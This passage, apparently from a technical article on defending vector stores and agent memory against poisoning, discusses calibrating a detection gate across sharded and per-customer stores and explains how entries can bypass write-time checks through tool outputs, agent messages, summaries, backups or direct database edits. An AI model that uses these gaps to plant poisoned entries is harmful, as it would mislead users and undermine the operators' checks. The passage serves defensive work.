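Suppose a company splits Pathak and Sharma's 100,000 documents equally among ten servers, and each server runs its own copy of their gate. The sentinel queries have about half a top-ten place per document in the full store, but 5.6 places per document on a server with only 10,000 documents. That is above the gate's limit of about four, so the gate would hold back many ordinary documents. The company could avoid this by combining the servers' results for each sentinel and using one threshold for the whole store.

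Splitting by customer is harder to work around. OWASP recommends keeping different groups' data apart, so a provider that serves many companies may have a small, separate store for each. A customer with 300 documents has too few for reliable calibration. The provider could calibrate on all its customers' embeddings together, but this would combine data that customers expect it to keep apart, and OWASP warns that attackers can recover text from embeddings. Public documents on similar subjects might be a safer substitute, but they may not resemble the customer's own.

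### Entries that bypass the check

Documents can also reach a store without being checked by the detector. AWS warns against checking only what arrives through the public interface, because an agent's memory also receives the output of tools, messages from other agents, and summaries of older notes. If half of an attacker's entries arrive by these unchecked routes, a detector with a recall of 90% stops only 45% of all the attacker's entries.

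Restored backups and direct changes to the database can bypass a write-time check as well, so Wanger proposes verifying the signatures of all stored embeddings every night or every hour. An operator could run an embedding detector on the same schedule, but only on entries with no record of an earlier check. This would add few alarms, but a poisoned entry could still reach users for up to a day before the scan found it.
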